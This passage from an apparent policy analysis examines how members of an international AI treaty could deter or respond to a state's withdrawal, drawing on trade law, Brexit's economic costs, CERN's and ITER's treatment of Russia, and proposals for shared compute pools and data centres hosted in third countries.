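He also leaves out catastrophic thresholds, levels of pollution beyond which damage becomes unlimited, and notes that they would raise different issues for treaty design. If a country left a climate treaty, the others could compensate by cutting their own emissions further. But the remaining members of an AI agreement cannot offset one state's forbidden model by training less if that model is dangerous enough, so their response has to change that state's behaviour.

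### Unfriendly measures and countermeasures

The law limits what the remaining members can do to a state that has left properly. International lawyers distinguish retorsion, which is unfriendly but breaks no obligation, from countermeasures, which would be illegal if they did not respond to another state's illegal act. Retorsion includes recalling an ambassador, stopping voluntary aid and refusing to renew an expiring agreement, and a government may take these steps against any state for any reason.

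Countermeasures have stricter conditions, which the International Law Commission set out in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The target must have broken an international obligation. The responding state must normally call on it to comply and offer to negotiate. The measure must be proportionate and aim to bring the target back into compliance, and it may not involve force. Withdrawal under a treaty's own terms breaks no obligation, so it cannot justify a countermeasure. Members that owe the departing state a trade concession still owe it after that state leaves.

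| Response | Legal footing after a lawful exit | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|
| Joint export controls on chips and chip-making tools | Export bans generally breach world trade rules unless the security exception covers them | Companies and countries that lose the sales |
| Tariffs on the departing state's goods | Tariffs above promised rates breach the same rules unless an exception covers them | Importers and consumers, and exporters if the state retaliates |
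| Refusing its AI developers data centres and cloud services | Depends on each member's promises on trade in services and foreign investment | Landlords, cloud companies and local customers |
| Barring its AI models from members' markets | Easier if the rule also covers every model trained outside the limits | Businesses that rely on those models |
| Releasing the other members from their own limits | Lawful if the treaty provides for it | Everyone, if the limits were worth having |

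The security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security in a war or "other emergency in international relations". World Trade Organization panels have begun to review such claims. In 2019 a panel accepted Russia's use of the exception against Ukraine, and in 2022 another rejected the American defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because it saw no emergency of that kind. A withdrawal that other governments feared would start an AI race fits that description better than steel imports do. A panel's ruling might not matter much, because the organisation's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the ruling without effect.

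An AI treaty could remove most of the doubt by having each member consent in advance to a list of measures the others could take if it leaves. That consent would have to remain binding after withdrawal, or it would lapse when the other members needed it. Advance consent would also protect governments such as the Netherlands and Japan from claims that they had broken trade promises by joining an export ban.

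If the departing state breaks a duty while withdrawing, such as the duty to remove large clusters in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the other members could respond with proportionate countermeasures. A strict exit procedure therefore gives the remaining members more legal options. A state that met every condition would face only retorsion, measures it had consented to and measures taken under the security exception, unless the draft's Protective Actions also applied to it.

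### Would the others carry it out?

A list of measures deters a government from withdrawing only if it expects the other members to use them. The record is mixed. Schmidt argues that when a departure harms members directly, they are more willing to accept losses in order to retaliate and less likely to leave retaliation to others. But when the United States left the Paris Agreement and the Iran nuclear deal, the other parties mainly expressed disappointment and reaffirmed their own commitments. Countries outside the Iran deal reacted even more mildly. Australia's prime minister said he regretted the decision and that the US president had long promised it.

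Joint export controls would hurt an AI programme more than any other measure, but unlike a small tariff, they cost the countries that impose them. They also fail if one important supplier drops out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three countries make parts that a departing state's chip industry cannot replace. Each loses sales worth 10 by joining an embargo. Each values the state's return to the treaty at 25, and the chance of that is 50% if all three maintain the embargo. Maintaining it is then worth 2.5 to each on average (half of 25, minus 10), so the departing state can break the embargo by offering any one of them a deal worth 3.

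The members could make the embargo harder to break by sharing its cost. If members that sell no chips agreed beforehand to cover half of the suppliers' lost sales, keeping to the embargo would be worth 7.5 to each supplier, and the departing state would have to offer three times as much. The payment would have to be automatic, because a promise to negotiate compensation after a withdrawal would give each supplier another reason to wait.

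Nordhaus excludes side payments from his model because countries could use them to draw others out of a coalition. In his example, three countries share gains of 300 equally, but any two can agree to change the division. Two of them can take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and the third can then make one of them a better offer. A state with a large market that left an AI agreement would be well placed to start a similar round of offers.

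Governments already bargain with access to chips. In May 2025 the United States agreed to let the United Arab Emirates import large numbers of advanced American chips. According to the White House, the Emirates promised in return to finance American data centres at least as large as their own and to bring their security rules closer to Washington's. This suggests that access to chips is valuable enough to attract members to an AI treaty and to keep importing countries in it. Weeks later, the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restriction after China agreed to speed up exports of rare earths. A state leaving the treaty therefore has reason to think that a government would trade away its technology controls again.

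### Releasing the others from the limits

Releasing the remaining members from their own limits after a withdrawal requires no embargo or coalition. In a treaty with many members, however, this internal penalty would destroy the agreement even if only one small state left. Between the United States and China the threat is credible, but it would not deter a state that wanted to leave in order to race.

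The release could be partial. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed on new limits for warships after Japan had left the talks. They capped battleship guns at 14 inches, on condition that Japan accepted the cap. Japan did not, and the limit rose to 16 inches. In 1938, when Japan would not disclose the size of the ships it was building, the three raised the maximum for battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. They kept the other limits and continued to exchange information until war ended the arrangement a year later.

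An AI treaty could let the remaining members train models as large as the departing state's, but no larger, under continued inspection. The departing state would gain less by leaving, since the others could match each increase without abandoning the treaty. The members would need good intelligence on the size of its training runs, and a member that wanted looser limits would have a motive to exaggerate that size, as governments often did with rival arsenals.

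Whether matching the departing state makes sense depends on what the limits are for. If governments mainly fear that a rival will pull ahead, matching restores the balance. If they fear the models themselves, as Scher and colleagues do, matching is a poor remedy, because several states would then be building models that the parties had agreed were too dangerous for anyone. Larger battleships did not pose this problem, because they did not endanger the states that built them. Governments that fear the models would need a response that stops the departing state. Of the responses listed, only the controls on chips and tools could do that, and they are also the most expensive to maintain.

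## What leaving the European Union cost the United Kingdom

The European Union (EU) imposed no sanctions on the United Kingdom for leaving, but the country lost the benefits of membership, which it had held since 1973. Economists have spent a decade measuring the cost, and no other exit from a deep agreement has produced as much evidence.

### Two years on the clock

Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union lets a member leave for any reason. Once it gives notice, the two sides negotiate a withdrawal agreement. If they have not concluded one after two years, EU law stops applying to the departing state unless that state and all the remaining members agree to extend the deadline.

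Britain voted to leave in June 2016, by 51.9 to 48.1 percent, and gave notice on 29 March 2017. The government then called an election, so talks began only in June 2017. The EU's negotiator wanted a deal by October 2018 to leave time for ratification, which cut the two years allowed for negotiation to about 16 months. The two sides agreed on a draft in November 2018, but the House of Commons rejected it three times. After three extensions, the country left on 31 January 2020. It stayed in the single market and customs union for a transition that ended on 31 December, a week after the two sides settled a trade agreement.

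The deadline put more pressure on Britain than on the EU. Without a deal, Britain would have lost its privileged access to its largest market overnight, while each remaining member would have lost such access to only one country. The EU used this advantage to refuse to discuss trade until Britain had made enough progress on money, citizens' rights and the Irish border, and Britain accepted that order on the first day of talks. Only the other governments could grant more time. Britain could have cancelled its notice to leave without their consent, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in December 2018, but no government that had promised to leave would have done so.

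In an AI treaty, the same deadline could favour the departing state. When the notice period ended, a state that wanted to race would be free to train without the treaty's limits, and the others would lose its restraint, so they would be the ones asking for an extension. To recreate the pressure of Article 50, negotiators would have to ensure that something the departing state needed, such as its supply of foreign chips, ended on the exit date unless the others agreed to continue it.

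### Measuring the economic loss

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's independent fiscal forecaster, has the most widely used estimate. Its *Brexit analysis* assumes that the trade agreement will leave long-run productivity 4 percent lower than if the country had stayed in the EU, and that exports and imports will both end up about 15 percent lower. The 4 percent is an average of outside studies of what would happen under a typical free trade agreement. Those forecasts varied widely, according to the Federal Trust's review of the evidence, *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025).

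The OBR thinks that about two-fifths of the productivity loss came before the new trade rules began, because uncertainty held back investment. In an earlier forecast, published in *The effect on productivity of leaving the EU*, it also attributed the loss to the resources that firms had spent preparing for Brexit, especially for the possibility of leaving without a deal.

In *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, a working paper with the same title as the Federal Trust's review, Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025) used two methods to try to measure the loss after the fact.

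The first compares Britain with 33 other advanced economies. Britain's output per person had grown at a similar rate to theirs before the referendum, so their later growth gives an estimate of how Britain might have grown as a member. There is no single right way to weight the 33 countries, so Bloom and colleagues tried five, including by size and by trade with Britain. By early 2025, British output per person was 6 to 10 percent lower than the comparison implied, with an average of 8 percent.

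The second method combines a monthly survey of British firms with their published accounts. For about 7,000 firms, Bloom and colleagues scored how closely each was tied to the EU before the vote, through exports, imports, staff, regulation, directors and ownership. They checked whether firms with closer ties did worse after 2016, relative to their own earlier growth, than firms with weaker ties. For a firm with average ties, investment growth was about 1.7 percentage points a year lower than it would otherwise have been, which left investment about 12 percent lower after seven years. Combining the losses in investment, employment and productivity gives an economy about 6 percent smaller.

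The firm method gives a lower figure partly because it assumes that Brexit did no harm to firms without EU ties, which were just under a fifth of the sample. A restaurant with no European staff or suppliers could still lose customers if Brexit made people poorer or more cautious. The country method includes such losses, along with the effects of anything else that affected Britain differently from the comparison countries, including the pandemic. The firm data also end about a year earlier. In a later version of the abstract, Bloom and colleagues narrow their estimate of lost investment from 12–18 percent to 12–13 percent and keep their estimate of lost output at 6–8 percent.

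Bloomberg's *Brexit Hit to UK Economy Double Official Estimate, Study Finds* (2025) compared this range with the OBR's 4 percent. Much of the gap comes from what each figure counts. Bloom and colleagues put the loss of productivity at 3 to 4 percent, close to the OBR's figure, and most of the remaining loss in their estimate comes from lower employment. However, the OBR expects its 4 percent loss in the long run, while Bloom and colleagues estimate a loss that had already happened by 2025.

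### Who disputes the figures

In *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'*, the economist Julian Jessop accepts that Brexit did some damage but thinks 8 percent is implausible. He points out that the British economy has grown by about 12 percent since 2016, and that another 8 percent would have made it the fastest-growing of the G7 group of large rich economies except for the United States. He objects most to one of the five weightings, in which an algorithm gives the United States 61 percent of the weight and Estonia 11 percent. He argues that American growth reflects cheap energy, heavy government spending and the AI boom. Measured per person, Britain did slightly worse than France and slightly better than Germany.

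This is a good objection to the highest estimates. It is weaker against the lowest, because the weighting that favours large nearby economies still gives a loss of 6 percent, and the firm method uses no foreign countries. Jessop also disputes the OBR's trade assumption. He thinks trade may be a few percent lower as a share of the economy, because strong exports of services have largely offset weak trade in goods. In *Ten years after the Brexit referendum*, Springford and Spisak (2026) reply that services exports grew because of worldwide demand after the pandemic, and that services exports to the EU are still 7 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. They put the overall loss at about 12 percent of exports to the EU and 16 percent of imports from it.

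Recent estimates of the loss vary widely. Saint-Etienne, Janson and Colin (2026), in *Sommet UE Royaume-Uni*, cite upward revisions to British productivity data and favor an estimate of 2 to 3 percent. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, a European Central Bank study estimates the loss at 7.5 percent of output per person in 2021–2025 and 10.3 percent in the long run. The IPPR's *Brexit has cut UK exports to the EU by 14.5 per cent* (2026) counts only lost exports of goods to the EU, so its estimate of the loss is much smaller.

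| Estimate | What it counts | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| OBR | Long-run productivity, from an average of forecasts | 4% |
| Bloom and colleagues, comparison countries | Output per person by early 2025 | 8% (6–10% across five weightings) |
| Bloom and colleagues, firm data | Total output by 2023/24 | 6% |
| European Central Bank, as reported by Kommersant | Output per person, 2021–2025 | 7.5% |
| Saint-Etienne and colleagues | Overall cost, as a judgement on the evidence | 2–3% |
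| IPPR | Lost exports of goods to the EU only | 0.63% of output a year |

Most economists put the loss from leaving at 4 to 6 percent (Nelson 2026, *The UK is still counting the cost of Brexit*). Even a 4 percent loss is many times what Nordhaus's 2 percent climate tariff would cost the United States.

The loss also came slowly. Bloom and colleagues estimate it at 4 to 6 percent after five years, close to what forecasters had predicted in 2016, and it kept growing after that. A government that expected a decisive lead in AI within a year or two would give little weight to a cost that took a decade to build up.

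Some of the loss came before exit, when firms did not know what rules would follow. In early 2019, about 55 percent of the firms surveyed named Brexit among their top three sources of uncertainty. An announced withdrawal from an AI treaty would also create uncertainty, but investors might put more money into the departing state's AI companies because they expected the limits on those companies to end.

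### Research funding, satellites and supercomputers

Britain also lost access to joint scientific projects, which are closer to what an AI treaty could offer its members than a single market is. How much this hurt depended on whether Britain could find a substitute.

The EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, has a budget of about €95 billion for 2021 to 2027. The trade agreement of December 2020 provided for Britain to take part as a paying associate, but the EU delayed this for three years during a dispute over Northern Ireland. Researchers in Britain who won grants from the European Research Council could keep them only by moving to an institution in a member or associated country. The British government promised to replace the money for successful applicants, but it could not assure European teams that their British partners would be eligible for the next round.

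The two sides settled the Northern Ireland dispute in February 2023 and agreed on Horizon that September. Britain rejoined Horizon on 1 January 2024. It pays an average of about €2.6 billion a year for Horizon and the Copernicus earth observation programme, but has no vote on how Horizon is run. The EU could thus withhold a benefit after exit and restore it when relations improved, although Britain had other reasons to settle, including trade and relations with Ireland and the United States.

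Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, has an open signal for anyone and an encrypted one for governments, armed forces and emergency services. Britain had put about £1.2 billion into the system by its own count, and a British company had built the navigation payloads for its satellites. In 2018 the European Commission said that Britain would lose automatic access to the encrypted signal and that British firms would lose their place in the most sensitive work. Both losses followed from security rules for non-members that Britain had helped to write as a member. The trade agreement did not restore either. Britain spent part of a £92 million budget designing its own system, then dropped the idea in 2020.

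The United Kingdom could not claim a refund, so its contribution worked like one of Williamson's hostages, a sunk investment that a party forfeits by leaving. But losing it did not change the country's decision to leave, partly because its armed forces could keep using the American GPS system. The United States or China would be in a similar position if it left a joint data centre, since each has plenty of data centres of its own.

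It is less clear that Britain lost access to European supercomputers by leaving. EuroHPC, which buys and runs them for the EU and its partners, began in 2018 while Britain was still a member of the EU, but Britain chose not to join. It joined in May 2024, after returning to Horizon, and could then compete for the research grants that Horizon funds. In October 2025 EuroHPC chose it as one of the partner countries to host an "AI Factory Antenna", a centre through which local researchers and companies can use a European AI supercomputer remotely. By then Britain had also built its own supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, with more than 5,000 Nvidia processors. For a state that can buy chips, losing shared computers mostly means expense and delay. The loss would be much more serious if the state's suppliers also stopped selling to it.

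### What Britain still owed

Article 50 does not specify a former member's obligations. Britain has three main continuing duties, which come from the Withdrawal Agreement it negotiated before leaving.

Britain agreed to pay its share of spending the EU had committed to while Britain was a member, and part of the pensions of EU staff. The government first estimated the bill at £35 billion to £39 billion. Most of it falls due in the early years, but pension payments will continue into the 2060s. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2017 that Britain would have no legal duty to pay if it left without a deal. The government agreed to pay largely because it wanted a transition period and a trade agreement.

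EU citizens who were living in Britain before the end of 2020, and British citizens living in the EU, can keep their rights to live and work where they are. British courts can refer questions about these rights to the EU's Court of Justice for eight years after the transition. Britain also set up a watchdog, the Independent Monitoring Authority, which sued the government. In that case, the High Court ruled in December 2022 that the Home Office could not strip people of their residence rights merely because they had not made a second application.

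To avoid checks on the land border with Ireland, Northern Ireland still follows many EU rules on goods, and some goods arriving from the rest of the United Kingdom face checks. The government introduced bills to override parts of this arrangement in 2020 and 2022. A minister told Parliament that the first bill would break international law "in a very specific and limited way". The government dropped the clauses that would have done so in December 2020, and abandoned the second bill after it reached a settlement with the EU in February 2023.

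Britain mostly kept these promises because it still needed things from the EU. The agreement lets the EU respond to a lasting breach by suspending parts of other deals, including the trade agreement, and the EU also proved willing to delay benefits Britain wanted, as it did with Horizon. A state leaving an AI treaty to race might want nothing comparable from the other members, and so would have no reason to negotiate such duties when it left.

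### Did the costs deter anyone?

The prospect of economic damage did not stop Britain from leaving the European Union. Before the vote, the government warned that leaving would cause "an immediate and profound shock" to the economy. The economy kept growing, which made the warning look foolish, although Nelson argues that it was wrong only about timing. In a YouGov poll of August 2017, 61 percent of Leave voters said that significant damage to the economy would be a price worth paying for Brexit.

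The prospect of a sudden loss had more effect on how Britain left. In September 2019, Parliament passed a law requiring the prime minister to ask for an extension if he had no deal, because most members feared the disruption of leaving without one. Withdrawal from an AI treaty would face fewer such checks. An American president might withdraw without a vote in Congress, and China's leaders could do so without risking defeat in a vote. Either government could weigh the costs more carefully than voters in a referendum, but fewer people would be able to stop it if it misjudged them.

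Support for leaving the EU has fallen in the remaining member states. *Support for Brexit-style referendum in other countries collapses*, in The London Economic, reports European Social Survey data on how people would vote in a referendum on membership. Between 2016–2017 and 2020–2022, the share choosing to leave fell in every member state with data. It fell from 28.6 to 15.4 percent in Finland and by 9.5 points in the Netherlands. Several Eurosceptic parties, including Marine Le Pen's in France, also stopped campaigning for exit. Ganderson's *Exiting after Brexit* (2023) summarises the research as showing that Europeans generally treat Brexit as a "cautionary fable".

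It is harder to show that the economic cost caused this. The same years brought a pandemic, joint EU borrowing to pay for the recovery and, near the end, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, all of which could have made membership look more valuable. *The Brexit deterrent* (Hobolt and colleagues, 2022) gives more direct evidence from an experiment in all 27 remaining member states. Telling people about Brexit's economic damage had no significant effect on their views, but telling them good news about Britain's regained sovereignty made them significantly more optimistic about leaving.

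The experiment tested a short piece of information, and many participants had probably already heard that Brexit was going badly, so it doesn't rule out an effect from years of news about political chaos in London. But it suggests that a visible benefit from one exit can encourage further exits even when people know the costs. The benefit of leaving an AI treaty would be easy to see if the first state to leave released a much stronger model a year later.

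The costs of leaving may have influenced Britain more after it left than before. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has said that the country lost more than it gained over the past ten years, and the debate about rejoining has revived. Such regret could lead a state to rejoin a trade bloc while most of the damage can still be repaired. It would be less useful for an AI treaty if the state had already spent several years building the models that the treaty was meant to prevent.

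### A market of 27 and a treaty between rivals

Leaving the EU cost Britain so much because its firms had built their supply chains around the bloc for more than four decades. Springford and Spisak attribute most of the lost trade to leaving the single market, with its shared regulations. Members of a new AI treaty could offer access to chips and joint research at once, but it would take many years for companies to depend on these benefits as British exporters depended on Europe. Until then, leaving would have a large cost only if the treaty were linked to existing trade.

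The remaining members also had little to fear from Britain's departure. It harmed some of their exporters, but it did not threaten their security, and none of them had to leave to keep up with Britain. They could hold to their terms while the approaching deadline put pressure on Britain. If the United States or China threatened to leave an AI treaty, the other would have much more to fear and might offer concessions to keep it in.

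Finally, Britain's economy was less than a fifth the size of the bloc it left. The EU accounts for more than 40 percent of British trade, so the barriers that reduced Britain's output by several percent had a far smaller effect on most of its neighbours. A small country leaving an AI treaty that both leading AI states supported would be in a similar position, but neither of those states depends so one-sidedly on the other.

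## Loss of shared compute and joint research

Britain could replace much of the European science funding it lost because it had money, universities and a supplier willing to sell it chips. A state without those would lose more by leaving an AI treaty whose members shared laboratories and computing power. The loss would also grow the longer a state had been a member. A member that can run its hospitals' and universities' AI on shared machines has little reason to buy its own chips or train its own operators, and after some years it may have neither.

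Suppose, with invented figures, that a state pays 1 a year for access to a shared data centre and gets a service worth 4 a year. A centre of its own would cost 3 a year to run and take two years to build. If the state leaves, it loses 3 a year until its own centre opens and 2 a year after that, plus the construction cost. A state that already runs enough data centres for its needs loses nothing by leaving and saves the fee.

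The threat of losing a shared service works only if the service is valuable, the departing state cannot replace it soon, the other members can shut that state out, and the state cannot take the benefit home. Compute meets the last two conditions fairly well, since an administrator can close an account in minutes and the chips stay where they are. Joint research meets them poorly, because laboratories publish their results and researchers go home.

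Substitutes also appear over time. Intelsat, a satellite network that a group of governments founded in 1964, had little competition at first. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* reports that Intelsat faced domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and became a private company in 2001. An AI pool could meet a rival sooner. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to found the organization. If it offered its members compute, a state could leave a Western pool for the Chinese one.

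### How CERN shut Russia out

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, recently withdrew access from Russia, a large partner that had observer status and a cooperation agreement but was never a member state. The agreement ran for five years and renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' written notice (CERN, 2023). CERN suspended Russia's observer status within two weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. But it let the agreement run out, so Russian institutes kept their access until 30 November 2024, two years and nine months after the invasion.

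About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the war, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Chemistry World (2024) reports that roughly 500 lost access. About 90 found posts in Europe or the United States and could stay. Several hundred others belonged to an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow, which has its own agreement with CERN. CERN kept that agreement but allowed no new projects under it. A Ukrainian-born physicist at CERN objected that Russia supplies nearly 80 percent of the Dubna institute's budget and 93 percent of its staff. An AI pool would need a rule to stop a departing state from keeping its access through an organisation it dominates.

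Because of the break, CERN and its partners also had to cover the 2.3 million Swiss francs a year that Russia would have paid towards running the experiments, and replace equipment worth 50 million francs.

World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024) reported that Moscow called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable". Russia went on with the war, but this is weak evidence about exit costs, because no government would give access to a particle accelerator much weight against a war it had already begun. The case does show other states that they can lose a shared facility over unrelated conduct. A government that expects this will keep some capacity of its own, so losing access to the pool will matter less to it. An AI treaty could reduce the problem by promising that only withdrawal or a breach of the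 treaty would end a member's access.

### Why ITER kept Russia

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, took the opposite course. Its members are the European Union, the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and Russia. *US Restricts Science Collaborations with Russia* (Ambrose, 2022) reports that the White House science office said in 2022 that there was "no provision for expulsion of a member state". The partners also needed Russian parts. *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* (Science|Business) describes Russia as a key supplier of a superconducting material for the reactor's magnets and notes that EU sanctions had long contained an exception for the project.

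Russia's position has since become more secure. Critics in European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026) complain that Russia has strengthened its role as a supplier during the war. In June 2026, ITER signed an agreement with Russia's Kurchatov Institute on joint research and training young scientists (ITER, 2026). According to the trade site RusCable, a second Russian institute will send engineers to commission the electrical equipment it built for the reactor, and the work is due to finish in 2031.

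ITER's 2006 founding agreement barred members from withdrawing in the first ten years, and the host, the EU's atomic energy community, may not withdraw at all. A state that leaves still owes its full share of the construction cost and, if it leaves once the reactor is running, its share of the dismantling cost. These terms would suit a shared data centre because they stop a departing state from leaving the others with its bill. No member has tested them. The United States left the project in 1999, during the earlier design phase. The others carried on with a smaller reactor, and the United States rejoined in 2003.

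CERN and ITER treated Russia differently largely because of their contracts. CERN only had to let an agreement lapse, while ITER's members would have had to rewrite a treaty, which Russia could block. An AI pool would do better to grant access through short, renewable contracts separate from the treaty. It should also avoid depending on any one member for a part that nobody else can make, since that member could then leave the treaty, or misbehave, and still expect the others to keep it in the pool.

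### Nuclear help as a reward for restraint

The IAEA inspects nuclear sites and also shares nuclear technology. Under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members that can help others use nuclear energy peacefully should do so. The agency's technical cooperation programme provides equipment, training and advice for cancer treatment, crop breeding, water management and nuclear power.

Two features weaken the programme as a deterrent to leaving the treaty. First, eligibility depends on membership of the agency rather than the treaty, so India, Pakistan and Israel can take part without having joined the treaty, and a state that left it would not automatically lose its projects. Second, the programme is small. The target for its main fund is somewhat under €100 million a year for about 150 countries and territories, an average of well under €1 million each.

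The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency can cut off aid to a state that breaks its inspection agreement. In June 1994 it suspended all but medical aid to North Korea, which had obstructed inspectors. Three days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the agency. In 2007 the board halted 22 of Iran's 55 aid projects after the Security Council had restricted such aid, and Iran went on enriching uranium. Little that either government valued depended on this aid. A poorer country whose cancer clinics depend on the agency's equipment and training would think harder before breaking its agreement, but few such countries have wanted nuclear weapons.

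### Current proposals

International compute proposals are at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). It summarises one by Belfield, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which includes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies to develop frontier AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a suggestion that several states together build large-scale compute for poorer countries. These countries have the fewest alternatives, so they would be the most vulnerable to losing it.

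Scher and colleagues would use pooling to keep countries from starting national programmes. Under the staged plan that accompanies their draft treaty, states set up pooled resources early so that other countries can benefit from AI without paying for fully independent programmes. In a separate post, MIRI calls access to the coalition's computing clusters a "natural carrot" for joining. The coalition would supervise the work and limit it to socially beneficial applications, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for membership.

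A member that left would lose this access and also have to give up its own large clusters under Article XV. The coalition would refuse it new chips and ban imports of its AI services, as it would for any outsider. MIRI also expects chips to wear out and become obsolete, so even a state that kept its machines would have fewer useful ones each year. Losing the pool would be serious mainly because of the chip controls, since a state that could buy chips freely would find the pool convenient but not necessary.

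Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) goes much further. It outlines a project, modeled on the early Intelsat, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Nine founding states, led by the United States with 52 percent of the votes, would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Every member would stop frontier training outside the project. The note describes itself as work in progress and almost certainly wrong in its details.

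The proposal has several protections against a founder that defects, aimed mainly at the United States, which would host half of the data centres. Leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If it proved technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that at least six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could use them. The United States could then not use the models alone, even if it seized the data centres on its soil. If one founder left with its portion, the other eight could still use them.

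The plan also distinguishes states that leave the project from states that race. A country outside the project that agrees not to train frontier models counts as "in good standing". It gets cheap but restricted use of the project's AI, may trade in AI products, and receives a share of the project's equity. Other outsiders get none of this and lose AI-related trade with the members. A former member that kept to the training ban could presumably qualify for good standing, while one that left to build its own frontier models could not. The Montreal Protocol treated non-members that obeyed its limits in a similar way.

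### How much a pool would matter to each state

Europe already pools compute on a modest scale through EuroHPC. A 2024 amendment let it set up AI Factories, which offer its supercomputers for training AI, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). EuroHPC's largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. In 2025 the European Commission proposed "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, a plausible size for a first international pool.

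The table compares these with a one-gigawatt data centre, the size American companies now build. According to Scher and colleagues, an Nvidia H100 chip uses 700 watts. Doubling that to allow for servers, cabling and cooling gives about 700,000 chips per gigawatt. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the real gap is larger.

| Facility | AI chips | Share of a one-gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer | about 5,400 | under 1% |
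| JUPITER | about 24,000 | 3% |
| An international pool the size of one planned gigafactory | 100,000 | 14% |
| A one-gigawatt American data centre | about 700,000 | 100% |

If ten states divided the pool equally, each could use 10,000 chips. Britain's share would be nearly twice what Isambard-AI provides, so leaving would take away about 65 percent of the two combined. The United States would lose 1.4 percent of its own chips and its share combined, even if it owned only a single one-gigawatt site, and it owns far more. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, but its largest companies also run clusters much larger than its share would be.

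The British figure somewhat overstates the loss, because British companies and universities can also rent chips from private cloud providers. A departing state would suffer the full loss only if companies in member states also stopped renting chips to it.

A shared compute pool could matter to the United States if it held most of the world's frontier capacity, as Forethought's project would, but Washington would first have to agree to put that capacity there. Forethought's reasons for the United States to join are shared costs, foreign talent, a secure chip supply and the threat that the Dutch, Japanese and South Koreans might withhold equipment. These reasons would be strongest before the project succeeded. Once it had produced a very powerful model, the United States would need its partners less, and the agreement would have to rely on the switches and divided models to keep it from leaving.

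### What a departing state takes with it

A member can also gain what it needs to manage alone through sharing. Russia's nuclear corporation, Rosatom, had to rebuild the country's superconductor industry to supply ITER, and Russia would keep the factories and engineers if it left. Rosatom's head told Юрьева, in *Лихачев оценил готовность реакторного комплекса ИТЭР в 85%*, that leaving had never been in question, but the corporation is also building its own fusion reactor in Russia.

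Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, in the early 1970s. Pakistan was never a partner, but Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for one of Urenco's Dutch subcontractors and took centrifuge designs home at the end of 1975. Those designs became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme.

How much joint work under an AI treaty would help a state that later leaves depends on what members do together. A pool that only runs existing models for hospitals, weather forecasters and schools would teach its users little about training a frontier model. A joint laboratory that built frontier models would train the people a state would need after leaving, and so shorten its breakout time. The laboratory would also benefit members more than the pool, so the design that gives them the most to lose by leaving would also help a departing state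 the most.

Keeping shared models on the pool's own servers would limit what leaks to members, provided that they did not see the methods behind the models either. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members get no access to models that others trained unless the owner grants it. But members would then be customers, and a government paying for a tenth of a laboratory may not accept that its scientists cannot see how the models work. It may keep a national team going for that reason.

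### Data centres in third countries

One of the stronger measures that Scher and colleagues left out of their draft would move key AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the treaty. The chips would then be a hostage in Williamson's sense. This could keep a leading state in the treaty, because by leaving it would risk losing its own computing capacity instead of a share in someone else's.

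Keeping members' chips abroad would work only if very few stayed at home. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a thousand of them would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. Suppose the United States sent abroad nine-tenths of the chips from a single one-gigawatt site. The remaining 70,000 chips could pass the limit in about ten hours and perform more than 400 times that many operations in six months. The other members would be safe from a sudden exit only if almost every large cluster were outside its owner's territory, including those used by armed forces and intelligence agencies.

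Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to agree to rely on data centers in a third country. Their companies would run much of the economy on machines that a foreign government could seize, and their intelligence agencies would worry about who had access to the sites. The host would have to be a country that both trusted and neither could coerce, but most states with enough electricity for such sites depend on one of the two for trade or protection.

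A host might also hesitate to act against a country that withdrew. After the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves, most of it held in Belgium. Russia had invaded despite keeping this money abroad. In late 2025 Belgium opposed a plan to use the money to fund a loan to Ukraine, partly because it feared legal claims and Russian retaliation. A small country hosting American or Chinese data centres would have similar fears about a more powerful owner.

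Partial sharing of compute is easier to imagine. American companies already build data centres in the Gulf and elsewhere for commercial reasons, and Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. A treaty could register those sites and oblige the host governments to close them to a state that gave notice of withdrawal. That state's companies would lose customers and some capacity, a real loss but well short of disarmament. Governments that wanted more control over each other's computing power would need a method that worked on chips in the owner's own territory.

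## Chips that stop working when a state leaves

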